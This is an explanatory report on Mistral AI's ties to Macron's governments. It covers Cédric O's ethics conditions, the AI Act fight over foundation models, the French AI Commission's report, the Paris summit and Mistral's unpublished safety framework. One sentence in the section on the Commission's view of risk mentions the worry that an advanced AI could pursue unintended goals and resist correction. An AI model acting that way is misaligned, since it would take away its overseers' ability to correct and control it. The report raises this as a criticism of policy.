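# Mistral AI and the French state under President Macron

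## Mistral AI's founding and the EU AI Act dispute of 2023

Mistral AI is a French company that trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Three researchers founded it in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch had worked at Google's DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Within months it was the French government's best hope for a domestic rival to OpenAI. President Emmanuel Macron's governments have since consulted the company, argued for it in Brussels, bought from it and indirectly invested in it. Critics say the relationship became too close, and that Mistral, with a former minister among its founders, turned France against binding rules for powerful AI models. This criticism dates from Mistral's first year, when the European Union was finishing its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act.

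### What Mistral sells, and why the state cared

Mensch described Mistral's founding under oath in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming while working at big American firms, and they set up Mistral on 28 April 2023 to counter it. They started with about fifteen people, mostly researchers, in France and England. Four weeks later the company raised 105 million euros. A later funding round valued it at 24 billion dollars, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

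Mistral began with an open-weight model. A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. OpenAI keeps the files for its main models private and sells access. Mistral published its file, so anyone could download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. ("Open-weight" is a more precise term than "open source" because publishing the weights does not mean publishing the training data.) Mensch told the deputies that publishing the weights was a way to displace established players.

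Mistral gives away some of its models and keeps others closed. It earns money by hosting models for customers, licensing software that companies install on their own computers, and building applications for large clients such as BNP Paribas and Stellantis. It charges for hosted models by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Mensch gave the example of one euro per million tokens sent in and three euros per million generated.

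The main argument for having such a company at home is that it reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. A foreign supplier can cut off a service, and Mensch argued that this matters most in defence, where armies now use AI for intelligence and battlefield decisions. He also argued that if Europe comes to spend a tenth of its wage bill on AI and imports all of it, the money will pay for research elsewhere. Mensch had a commercial interest in making these arguments, but French officials had their own reasons to welcome them, and there were few other candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, which left Mistral more or less alone.

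### Cédric O

The former minister is Cédric O (the single letter is his surname). He was treasurer of Macron's 2017 campaign, then advised the president and the prime minister, and became secretary of state for digital affairs in March 2019, according to a biography from the Prairie Institute, a Paris AI research centre. He left office in May 2022. That July he founded a consultancy, Nopeunteo, and was its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Through Nopeunteo he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

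For three years after leaving office, a French minister needs clearance for paid work in a company. The body that gives it is the HATVP, the authority that checks the interests of public officials. Its ruling on the consultancy, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), let O go ahead on conditions:

- Until 20 May 2025 he could neither work for nor approach the ministries in charge of the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs. A similar bar for the public accounts ministry ended in July 2023.
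- He could not approach ministers still in office who had served alongside him, or various former ministerial advisers still in public posts. This ran for three years from the end of each working relationship.
- He could not work for, advise or invest in any company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped take decisions about as a minister in the previous three years, or in firms closely tied to one.

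The authority also suggested that he consult it before taking a digital client or buying into a digital company. That was advice.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the HATVP's ruling forbade O to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. This account is roughly right about lobbying, and for most purposes that bar did last three years, but it is wrong about shares. The ruling contains no general ban on technology shares, and the ban it does contain could hardly apply to Mistral, which did not exist until eleven months after O left office.

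HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred O from joining the board of Atos, a French IT group, because his office had advised on state subsidies to Atos for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services. Two later rulings, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) on a training company and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) on an education business, again gave him permission with conditions. Mistral does not appear in any of the four rulings.

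The 2022 conditions did not mention the EU institutions or the Élysée, the president's office, and in French law the president is not a member of the government. O could therefore lobby in Brussels, sign open letters and arguably talk to Macron himself, but calling the finance ministry on Mistral's behalf would have been a breach. It is not publicly established whether he ever made such a call. The HATVP confirmed in 2024 that it had opened a file on him, Electron Libre reported. In February 2026 a deputy raised the case, without naming O, at a confirmation hearing for the authority's president, Jean Maïa. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce the conditions it sets, and that a new inspection plan was meant to help.

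Corporate Europe Observatory writes that O's shares "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". It does not mention a sale, and such a figure for an unlisted company is normally an estimate of what the holding is worth. Even if he had not sold them, shares worth that much gave O a strong personal interest in how the AI Act turned out.

### The fight over foundation models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by use. It set strict rules for software that sorts job applicants and almost none for spam filters. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted this scheme badly because one model can serve thousands of uses. Lawmakers then had to decide whether to put duties on the developers of such models, which were usually called foundation models at the time and are called general-purpose AI models in the final law.

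Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) traces the dispute through internal documents. In late 2022 the member states agreed that some requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose ones, but left the difficult details for later. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft went further. It would have required every developer of a foundation model to show how it dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have had to publish a summary of their copyrighted training material.

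By October, negotiators for the Parliament, the Commission and the member states were discussing tiers of rules for foundation models. Providers of all foundation models would have some duties, including taking measures to respect EU copyright law. Providers of "very capable" models, meaning those beyond the current state of the art, would also face regular outside vetting and independent audits, and would need a strategy for reducing risk. One estimate put about ten providers in this top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

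At a meeting in November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. In a joint paper that Reuters reported on 18 November 2023, the three countries instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Binding law would cover only applications, while developers of foundation models would publish model cards, documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, though a system of sanctions could follow if companies broke the codes.

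The three governments did not get what they wanted. After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, the negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding rules for models. Macron criticised the deal in Toulouse on 11 December, warning that Europe could choose to regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France held out for several more weeks before the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024.

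The result was mild for Mistral. Any developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence with public weights are exempt from the documentation and information-sharing requirements.

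The heavier obligations apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and open models are not exempt. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. In March 2024, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded this threshold. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

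The final law was only a partial win for industry. Negotiators had dropped the outside audits discussed in October and most of what the Parliament wanted for ordinary models. But France had opposed any binding rules for models, and the law includes them, with the strictest reserved for the models most likely to be dangerous.

### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest 15 million euros and offer Mistral's models through its cloud service. Mistral Large, the new flagship model in the deal, was closed.

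The deal angered members of the European Parliament who had spent the autumn hearing about European champions and digital sovereignty. Green members asked two European commissioners, Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, people close to the talks had noticed the American companies' lobbying tail off towards the end, as if Mistral were doing the work for them.

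There is little evidence for the suspicion, though it is understandable. The sum was about a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first month. Microsoft and Mistral agreed on some points, but in October 2023 Microsoft was telling governments to regulate "only the most capable" models, a position closer to the final law than to the French one. Knowing when the deal was first discussed would settle much of the question, but that date is not public.

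Corporate Europe Observatory's article includes no reply from Mistral or the French government. Mensch came closest to answering at his 2026 hearing, but his remarks concerned foreign capital in general, not what Mistral told French officials in 2023. He said that Mistral would gladly have taken European venture investors but found none large enough, that American funds held less than 30 per cent, and that the company had turned down offers to buy it.

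### Did Mistral move France?

Mistral clearly had access to senior French and EU officials. Macron hosted Mistral and Dust, another Paris AI start-up, for dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the top of the state announce it the next. When Mistral was barely two months old, it met the head of the European Commission's digital department. O and Mensch both sat on the expert commission on AI that the French government set up that September. O argued publicly that the proposed rules would in practice prohibit European language models, while the government was calling the same rules too stringent.

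As a minister in 2022, Cédric O told a New York audience, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." A year later he helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies attacked the Act. When a deputy asked him about this apparent change on 13 May 2026, he replied under oath that his positions had not moved "one iota". He said he had always supported rules for risky uses, and that the parts he objected to, which regulate the technology itself, were not added to the text until September 2023 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

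The distinction is real, and he still holds to it. He told the deputies he would accept strong obligations on risky applications or on companies with very many users, but called a threshold based on training power senseless. His September date is about right for the tiers but too late for the idea of regulating models. The Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023, and the open letter complained about those duties at the end of that month. He also told the deputies that a developer above the threshold has to seek authorisation, when the Act requires notification. The deputies did not question him about the HATVP's conditions or the value of his shares.

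However, little of the French position originated with Mistral. In March 2023, a month before Mistral was founded, Microsoft was urging the Commission to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, and OpenAI had made the same argument earlier. Germany, which had its own AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, took the same position as France, and so did Italy, where neither company was based. Macron's governments had also been courting technology investors since 2017. O told the inquiry that the most important decision for French technology in Macron's two terms was the flat tax on investment income, and that yearly investment in French start-ups had risen from 2 billion euros in 2016 to about 15 billion in 2022. A government with that record would have been wary of placing new burdens on a promising AI company even without lobbying.

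In the German case, campaigners obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha asked for rules on applications and none on models, a position the German government took up. Corporate Europe Observatory cites no comparable document for Mistral. Polu's remark is suggestive, but the article does not specify what the announcement was, and it could as easily have been about funding as about the Act.

Most likely, Mistral strengthened a preference the government already had. In late 2022 France could accept vague requirements for general-purpose models, since no French company was trying to build one at the frontier. By the autumn of 2023 Mistral was, and its adviser was a man Macron had worked with for years. That would explain why France fought so hard on this point, and risked the whole law over it, even if Mistral did not write the policy.

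### After the Act

The dispute then turned to how the rules would apply. The Commission had a code of practice drawn up to help developers of general-purpose models comply, and Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported lobbying over the code as well. Mistral signed the voluntary code in July 2025, but Meta refused to sign it.

In the same month, according to BeBeez, Mistral's founders, including Mensch, signed a letter from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of about sixty European companies. The letter asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Mensch was still complaining in May 2026, when he told the National Assembly that overlapping European rules on data, copyright and AI kept five people at Mistral busy with compliance. He called this tiresome but manageable for a company of Mistral's size, and said it would frighten off someone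 starting out.

The EU did grant a delay, but a narrower one. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). It left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which O had fought and which had applied since August 2025. O says he always supported the rules on risky uses, and he told the inquiry that he regretted their postponement, especially where children are concerned. His new company sells AI tools for education to parents.

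## The French AI Commission and its March 2024 report

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the French AI Commission on 19 September 2023, while French officials were negotiating the AI Act in Brussels. The group of experts was to advise the government on what France should do about AI at home. Borne put Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot in charge. Aghion is an economist of innovation who later shared the 2025 Nobel prize, and Bouverot is a former telecoms executive who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite Paris university. Mensch and O were both members, though Mistral was not yet five months old.

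### The members and their employers

The fifteen members met on Fridays at the Collège de France, assisted by fifteen rapporteurs. They held 23 plenary sessions and heard from about 600 experts and interested parties before delivering their report to Macron on 13 March 2024. Some 7,000 people also answered their questions through a government consultation app.

Four of the fifteen members worked for or advised companies that build large AI models. They were Mensch, O, Yann LeCun (then chief AI scientist at Meta) and Joëlle Barral (a research director at Google DeepMind). Bernard Charlès of the software company Dassault Systèmes and Luc Julia of Renault came from businesses that use AI. The rest included public researchers, a law professor and a trade unionist.

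According to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), the government appointed the members "in a personal capacity", for their expertise. The report's account of its method discusses independence only from the executive and parliament. It does not address members' employers or shareholdings, or whether members should step back from decisions affecting their own companies. The list of members gives only names, and so omits Arthur Mensch's role at Mistral.

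O's position was the most awkward because he was also advising Mistral on dealing with governments for nearly all of the period when the Commission formed its views, from September 2023 to February 2024.

The co-chairs presented the report to parliament on 26 March 2024. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), deputies and senators asked about budgets, health data, the French language, rural councils and computer chips, but not about the employers of the Commission's members. Bouverot mentioned a new institute on AI and society, founded by the École normale supérieure and Paris Dauphine University, and stressed that it was fully independent of the big technology companies. She evidently thought this independence was valuable for public debate about risk, but her own Commission lacked it. Bouverot advises a number of technology companies,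 according to *Anne Bouverot*, a speaker biography from the Paris Peace Forum.

The Commission had good reason to involve people like Mensch. In late 2023 very few people in France had trained a large language model, and without any of them the Commission could easily have recommended expensive and useless measures. But it heard 600 people as witnesses, and it could have questioned Mensch at length as one of them without giving him a say in the conclusions. It could also have given him a say and printed his interests next to his name.

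### The recommendations

The Commission argued mainly that France was falling behind and should spend more. It counted 2.8 billion dollars of venture capital going into French AI in 2022, compared with 56.8 billion in the United States. It estimated that AI could raise France's annual GDP by 250 to 420 billion euros after ten years, and asked for about 5 billion euros of public money a year for five years. Bouverot told parliament that the state had so far committed about 3 billion over eight years, so the proposal would have raised the annual rate roughly thirteenfold. Aghion defended the sum, saying it was 0.3 per cent of public spending and an investment in growth that would later help repay the public debt.

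The report contains 25 recommendations with a price against each. These are the ones that bear most on a company like Mistral:

| Recommendation | Public cost over five years | Likely effect on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| European chips for AI | €7.7 billion | Slow and indirect |
| Digital and AI capacity in public services | €5.5 billion | Possible contracts |
| Investment in digital companies | €3.6 billion | Possible funding |
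| Use of AI by businesses, favouring European products | €2.6 billion | More customers |
| Computing power in France and Europe | €1 billion | Cheaper, more secure training |
| Global AI governance | €300 million | None obvious |
| Reform of personal data rules | €16 million | Easier access to data |
| Evaluation of AI systems | €15 million | More scrutiny, perhaps more trust |
| Support for open models | €0 | Backing for its early strategy |
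| Training-data transparency | €0 | Extra work |

The proposals on computing power suited Mistral best. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and the Commission wanted a tax credit for research projects that rented computing power from data centres in France. Foreign companies with research teams in Paris might have claimed it too, since the credit depended on where the computers were. The Commission also proposed a joint European order to secure supply, and public guarantees of use for companies that built data centres.

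Whether Mistral would benefit from the proposed "France & AI" fund is harder to judge. The fund was to have 10 billion euros, 7 billion from companies and 3 billion from the state. It was meant for start-ups in applied AI and for smaller firms modernising with AI, whereas Mistral makes the underlying models. However, the Commission also complained that European funds rarely invest more than 30 million euros at a time, when some companies need hundreds of millions or even billions. In early 2024, almost no other French company fitted that description as well as Mistral.

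For the longer term, the Commission wanted to steer household savings, such as life insurance, towards innovation. O repeated this argument to the Assemblée nationale inquiry in May 2026, saying that Europe's main problem with sovereignty was money and that its savings were invested in property and government bonds.

The Commission's table put the cost of supporting open models at zero, but that support may have been worth as much to Mistral as the money. The Commission argued that outsiders can inspect and improve an open model, and that new companies can build on it instead of training their own. It wanted to protect individual contributors from liability for what a company does with their model. It named Meta and Mistral as examples of companies that had partly opened their models. The chapter does not mention that LeCun worked for Meta and Mensch ran Mistral.

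The French Artificial Intelligence Commission made a similar omission when it discussed competition. It warned that money from the digital giants could give them a form of control over AI developers, and cited OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon and Google. It did not mention Mistral's own deal with Microsoft, announced two weeks before the report came out. That deal was far smaller, but the Commission could easily have added a sentence about it.

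Some of the proposals would have constrained Mistral. The Commission wanted France to enforce the AI Act's requirement that developers disclose what they trained their models on, although by the simplest possible means. It also wanted auditors to be independent of the suppliers of AI systems, and a coalition of countries to found a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their audits. Four months earlier, France had been telling the EU that the developers of foundation models should regulate themselves. The difference is decent evidence that Mistral did not dictate the report, although a company can easily support a global body that may never exist.

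### How the Commission treated risk

The first half of the report is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it", and the chapter "Should we be afraid of AI?" opens with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." The Commission compared AI to the railways. People once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which was nonsense, but railways also caused serious accidents that governments had to deal with. The Commission likewise saw AI as a useful technology with real dangers that called for a proportionate response.

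The Commission sorted the risks of AI into three groups. Risks of imperfection include false answers, bias and leaks of private data. Risks of malicious use include cybercrime and disinformation. Among systemic risks, which affect society as a whole, the Commission worried most about a few companies and countries controlling the most advanced systems. Its diagram of risks also lists "critical emergent behavior", meaning dangerous behaviour that nobody designed, but the chapter never explains the term.

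The Commission discussed human extinction only briefly, in a chapter meant to weigh such warnings. It noted that experts had signed a statement in spring 2023 comparing the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The footnote mistakenly cites the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The extinction statement came from the Center for AI Safety two months later, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

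The commission's substantive answer was that no AI could yet outperform people at everything, let alone threaten humanity. It called such prospects hypothetical and said they "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". That fairly described the models of early 2024, but it does not answer the statement's signatories, most of whom were worried about later systems.

The passages on weapons have the same weakness. Citing a study by RAND, an American research institute, the Commission wrote that generative AI did not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. RAND had studied only biological attacks. It compared how well teams planned them with and without language models available in 2023, and did not test production.

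The Commission relied on the same study to conclude that open models "do not pose any significant additional risk compared with closed models". It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70 per cent and make it easier to create sexual images of people without their consent. But it argued that restricting open models would not reduce the risk, because models that could do these things were already widely available online. This argument holds for abilities that are already public, but not for a future model with a new and dangerous ability, because a developer cannot take back the weights after publishing them.

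A later chapter, "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?", answers yes. The Commission expected machines to surpass people in more and more areas. It thought this would happen gradually, but gave little evidence for that. It also thought that by the end of the decade AI systems would probably be helping people continuously, in every task.

In the chapter's bad future, information is manipulated, workers have no place and a few companies take most of the wealth. The chapter leaves out the possibility that people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Safety researchers worry that such a system could pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction, and gradual progress would not remove that worry. The Commission's remedy was to invest in mastering the technology.

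The commission drew one practical conclusion from the talk of existential risk, which was that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new dangers early. It set aside 15 million euros over five years for this, less than 0.1% of the plan. Testing models is much cheaper than making chips, but Britain had put an initial 100 million pounds into the task force that became its AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

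The co-chairs discussed the risks of AI when they gave evidence to parliament after the report, but catastrophic risk did not come up. Aghion said the public feared that AI would eliminate jobs and concentrate power and wealth in few hands. Bouverot said society had noticed the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake. When a senator asked about deepfakes, Bouverot pointed to watermarking, punishing fraud and teaching children about AI from nursery school.

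### The counter-report and Mensch's influence

The sharpest criticism came from Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. It led a counter-report whose main complaints were that the commission's members had conflicts of interest, that none of them was a specialist in AI safety, and that the commission's report left out major risks.

The complaint about conflicts of interest is sound, at least as a complaint about disclosure, and so is the one about safety specialists. The Commission had distinguished machine-learning researchers, but nobody known mainly for work on keeping advanced systems under control. Its most famous researcher, LeCun, had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatened humanity. The third complaint goes a little too far, since the Commission did mention extinction, biological weapons and emergent behaviour, though only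 in a few sentences.

It is unclear how much of this was Mensch's doing. The members gave the text their "general approval", and it represents a majority consensus, so it does not show who agreed with what. The Commission published no account of who proposed each recommendation, or of whether Mensch took part in discussions of open models or computing subsidies.

One footnote does resemble Mistral's position in the AI Act dispute. Discussing American rules, the Commission called the number of training operations a poor measure of a model's power, because a developer could train a model in pieces to stay under a threshold, or cross it by refining a model for a narrower purpose. O has also criticized the AI Act's threshold. But many researchers with no stake in Mistral doubt such thresholds, and LeCun or the rapporteurs could just as well have written the footnote.

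The Commission would probably have asked for money, chips and data whether or not Mensch was on it, because the government had asked it to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution" and one of its co-chairs had built his career on the economics of innovation. The Commission's membership is more likely to have affected the pages on risk and open models, which made confident claims on thin evidence. Several members' employers stood to gain from those claims, and no other member had the background to challenge them.

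### What became of the recommendations

At the hearing, deputy Pierre Henriet asked who would make sure any of this happened. Bouverot turned the question back to parliament and suggested that the Commission might check on progress every six months. Funding was already a problem, and Senator David Ros brought up the cuts the government had just announced to research and higher education.

France never committed close to 5 billion euros a year. Neither the "France & AI" fund nor the computing tax credit appeared in the form the Commission had proposed, and public money reached AI companies by other routes, chiefly Bpifrance. The push for data centres came to rely on private investors. In May 2026 Mensch was still asking the Assemblée nationale inquiry for faster building permits, reserved electricity and a unified European capital market, much as the Commission had two years before. By then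 he was more interested in public orders than in subsidies.

The Commission's cheaper proposals did better. In May 2024 Macron announced 400 million euros for nine university centres to train AI specialists, although the competition to choose them was already open when the Commission reported. The National Digital Council, co-chaired by Commission member Gilles Babinet, organised the "AI cafés" that the Commission had suggested for public debate. Nobody founded the World AI Organization that the Commission had proposed, but its proposal for an international fund for public-interest AI had a successor in Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit. Bouverot was Macron's envoy for the summit, and Martin Tisné, another Commission member, led the work on the foundation.

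The government later replaced the National Digital Council with the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (Council for AI and Digital Affairs), co-chaired by Bouverot. Its member list does not include Mensch or O, but it does include Gabriel Hubert, who founded Dust with Stanislas Polu.

Later policy most clearly matched the Commission's advice on evaluation. The Commission had opposed a single French "AI Safety Office" to enforce the AI Act because it believed every regulator needed to learn about AI, and had recommended shared technical expertise instead. In September 2025 the government proposed a similar approach, dividing enforcement among existing authorities.

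On 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit, the government announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. This partnership pools the expertise of four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it together.

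The Commission influenced the creation of INESIA, but so did developments abroad. Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes before the Commission reported, and France needed a comparable body to take part in the international network that followed. INESIA is a public body that studies risks to national security and tests how reliable models are. Its work includes looking for the dangers that the Commission discussed only briefly, but it has no power to block a model's release.

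## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international meetings that Britain had started to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, but those dangers were a minor topic in Paris. Macron used the summit to announce 109 billion euros of private investment and to promote Mistral. The company had promised to publish a safety framework before the summit opened but had not done so.

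### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It wanted governments to agree that the most capable models might do serious harm, and companies to let outsiders test them. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration acknowledging that the harm could be catastrophic. Eight companies agreed to give deeper access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

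Britain and South Korea ran the second summit, mostly online, in May 2024. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that the agenda now covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, among them France, Britain and the United States. Sixteen companies, including Mistral, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

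The first summit, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit, and the second was called the AI Seoul Summit. The French government called its own the AI Action Summit and brought in India as co-chair. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under "trust". The programme around the summit included a scientific conference, a cultural weekend and a business day at Station F, a Paris start-up campus.

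### The declaration and the speeches

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), "safe" appears in lists of adjectives, and one three-sentence paragraph deals with trust and safety. There, the signatories commended the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised more work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They did not mention weapons or loss of control, or ask whether the companies had kept those commitments.

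The signatories of the summit's statement gave more space to access for poorer countries, to jobs, and to energy, which no earlier summit had discussed. They also favoured open models and wanted to avoid market concentration. Both positions suited Mistral, but they also suited most of the countries attending, which had no AI giants of their own.

Macron addressed investors and entrepreneurs on the first evening. In the speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he promised simpler regulation and permits as fast as those for rebuilding Notre-Dame. He urged European companies to buy European, and mentioned that Peugeot and Citroën, both owned by Stellantis, had just finalised an agreement with Mistral. He also promised to protect children, copyright and human creativity. He left discussion of "smart regulation" to the next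 day's meeting of leaders and did not mention dangerous models.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, was blunter the next morning. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025), adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could cripple the industry. Deseret News (2025) reported that he called content moderation "authoritarian censorship" and refused to sign the declaration. His speech is the best public explanation of why the United States refused.

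Britain did not sign either, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. It denied that it was following Washington.

### Le Chat and the contracts

Mistral released Le Chat, its AI assistant, as a phone app on 6 February, four days before the summit. On 9 February Macron told viewers of the public channel France 2 to download it instead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. It was remarkable for a president to recommend one company's product over a named competitor's. Le Chat reached first place among free iPhone apps in France and passed a million downloads within two weeks. It is impossible to say how many of those downloads were due to Macron, since the app was new and the French press was already covering it widely.

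The downloads did not turn Mistral into a consumer company. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in May 2026 that its business with the general public was not significant. The contracts with large companies, announced before and during the summit, mattered more. Börsen-Zeitung's *Mistral AI the superstar of the AI Action Summit in Paris* describes several of them:

- Orange, the telecoms group, agreed to do joint research on networks for AI and to offer Le Chat Pro and Mistral's coding model to business customers.
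- Its competitor Free, part of the Iliad group, had already announced a partnership, as had Stellantis and the environmental services company Veolia.
- Cisco, the American network equipment maker, expanded an existing partnership to build an AI agent for handling customer renewals.

Mistral also agreed to develop military AI with Helsing, a German defence company.

In the same week, Mensch told the TV channel TF1 that Mistral aimed to be a global market leader. The company needed customers more than investors. Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of the public investment bank Bpifrance, said Mistral had to reach 500 million euros of revenue in 2025 but could raise two or three billion "by snapping their fingers". The summit gave Mistral a large audience of possible customers, and Macron told them to buy European.

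Companies save announcements for such occasions, and some of these partnerships would have happened without the summit.

### The 109 billion euros

Macron compared the 109 billion euros with recent American announcements and said it was on the right scale, given the relative size of the two markets. He presumably meant Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House in January. The French total consisted of private pledges, mostly for data centres, spread over several years.

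Börsen-Zeitung reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to put 50 billion euros into a campus with a data centre, research and teaching, although the official range was 30 to 50 billion. Brookfield, a Canadian investment manager, promised 15 billion for a data centre. On those figures, these two foreign investors would supply about three-fifths of the total. Iliad promised 3 billion. Fluidstack from Britain, Evroc from Sweden, Sesterce from France and three American property and data-centre companies planned to invest several billion each.

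Mistral planned its own first French data centre, which Mensch said would cost several billion euros. That was a few per cent of the total, and Mistral would have to find the money.

Mistral also has a stake in the Emirati project, now called Campus IA. The site is at Fouju, south-east of Paris, in the constituency of the left-wing deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin. At the May 2026 hearing, he put the contribution of MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, at 35 billion euros. The campus will cover about 100 hectares of farmland and draw 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of the nuclear reactor at Flamanville. Saint-Martin asked how the project fitted with digital sovereignty and whether the campus would host any research.

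Mensch replied that Mistral's role was "très mineur" (very minor) and its stake tiny. He said he had not chosen the name and had no information about the place of research. Mistral would rent part of the site, and another part would serve the "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies. He had just complained about their hold on Europe. The next data centre Mistral was planning for itself in France would draw 80 megawatts, about a seventeenth of the low estimate for the campus's power.

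He defended the foreign money on the grounds that no European investor could spend tens of billions on one site and that Bpifrance had a seat on the board. These are reasonable arguments for building the campus, but they only weakly support calling it a sovereign project.

The investment drive may even hurt Mistral. Macron told investors that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the previous year, so they had only to "plug, baby, plug". In 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, Mensch cited the same figure when he warned deputies that the richest companies would use up this surplus within two years, leaving none for anyone else until France built new power stations.

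### The missing safety framework

At Seoul, Mistral had promised to publish a document explaining how it would measure the severe risks of its most advanced models, such as misuse by criminals. The document was to set out which risks would be intolerable and how the company would stay below that threshold. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Mistral and the other companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. They were to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit.

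Mistral missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American group that monitors AI companies, found on 19 February that most signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. But Meta had published a framework a week before the summit, and xAI had at least produced a draft.

Most of the other signatories had caught up by December 2025. Ten of the original sixteen had published frameworks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. IBM and Samsung had published something less complete, and Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none.

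Mistral still had no safety framework in June 2026, when researchers finished collecting evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's expert panel ranked Mistral last of nine companies, with an F for safety frameworks and an F overall. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and Mistral did not answer its survey. The lack of a framework is easier to check than the overall grade, which partly reflects what Mistral chose not to disclose.

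Mistral may have a safety framework that the public cannot read. In July 2025 it signed the European code of practice, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission, but not necessarily to publish it in full. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish its framework.

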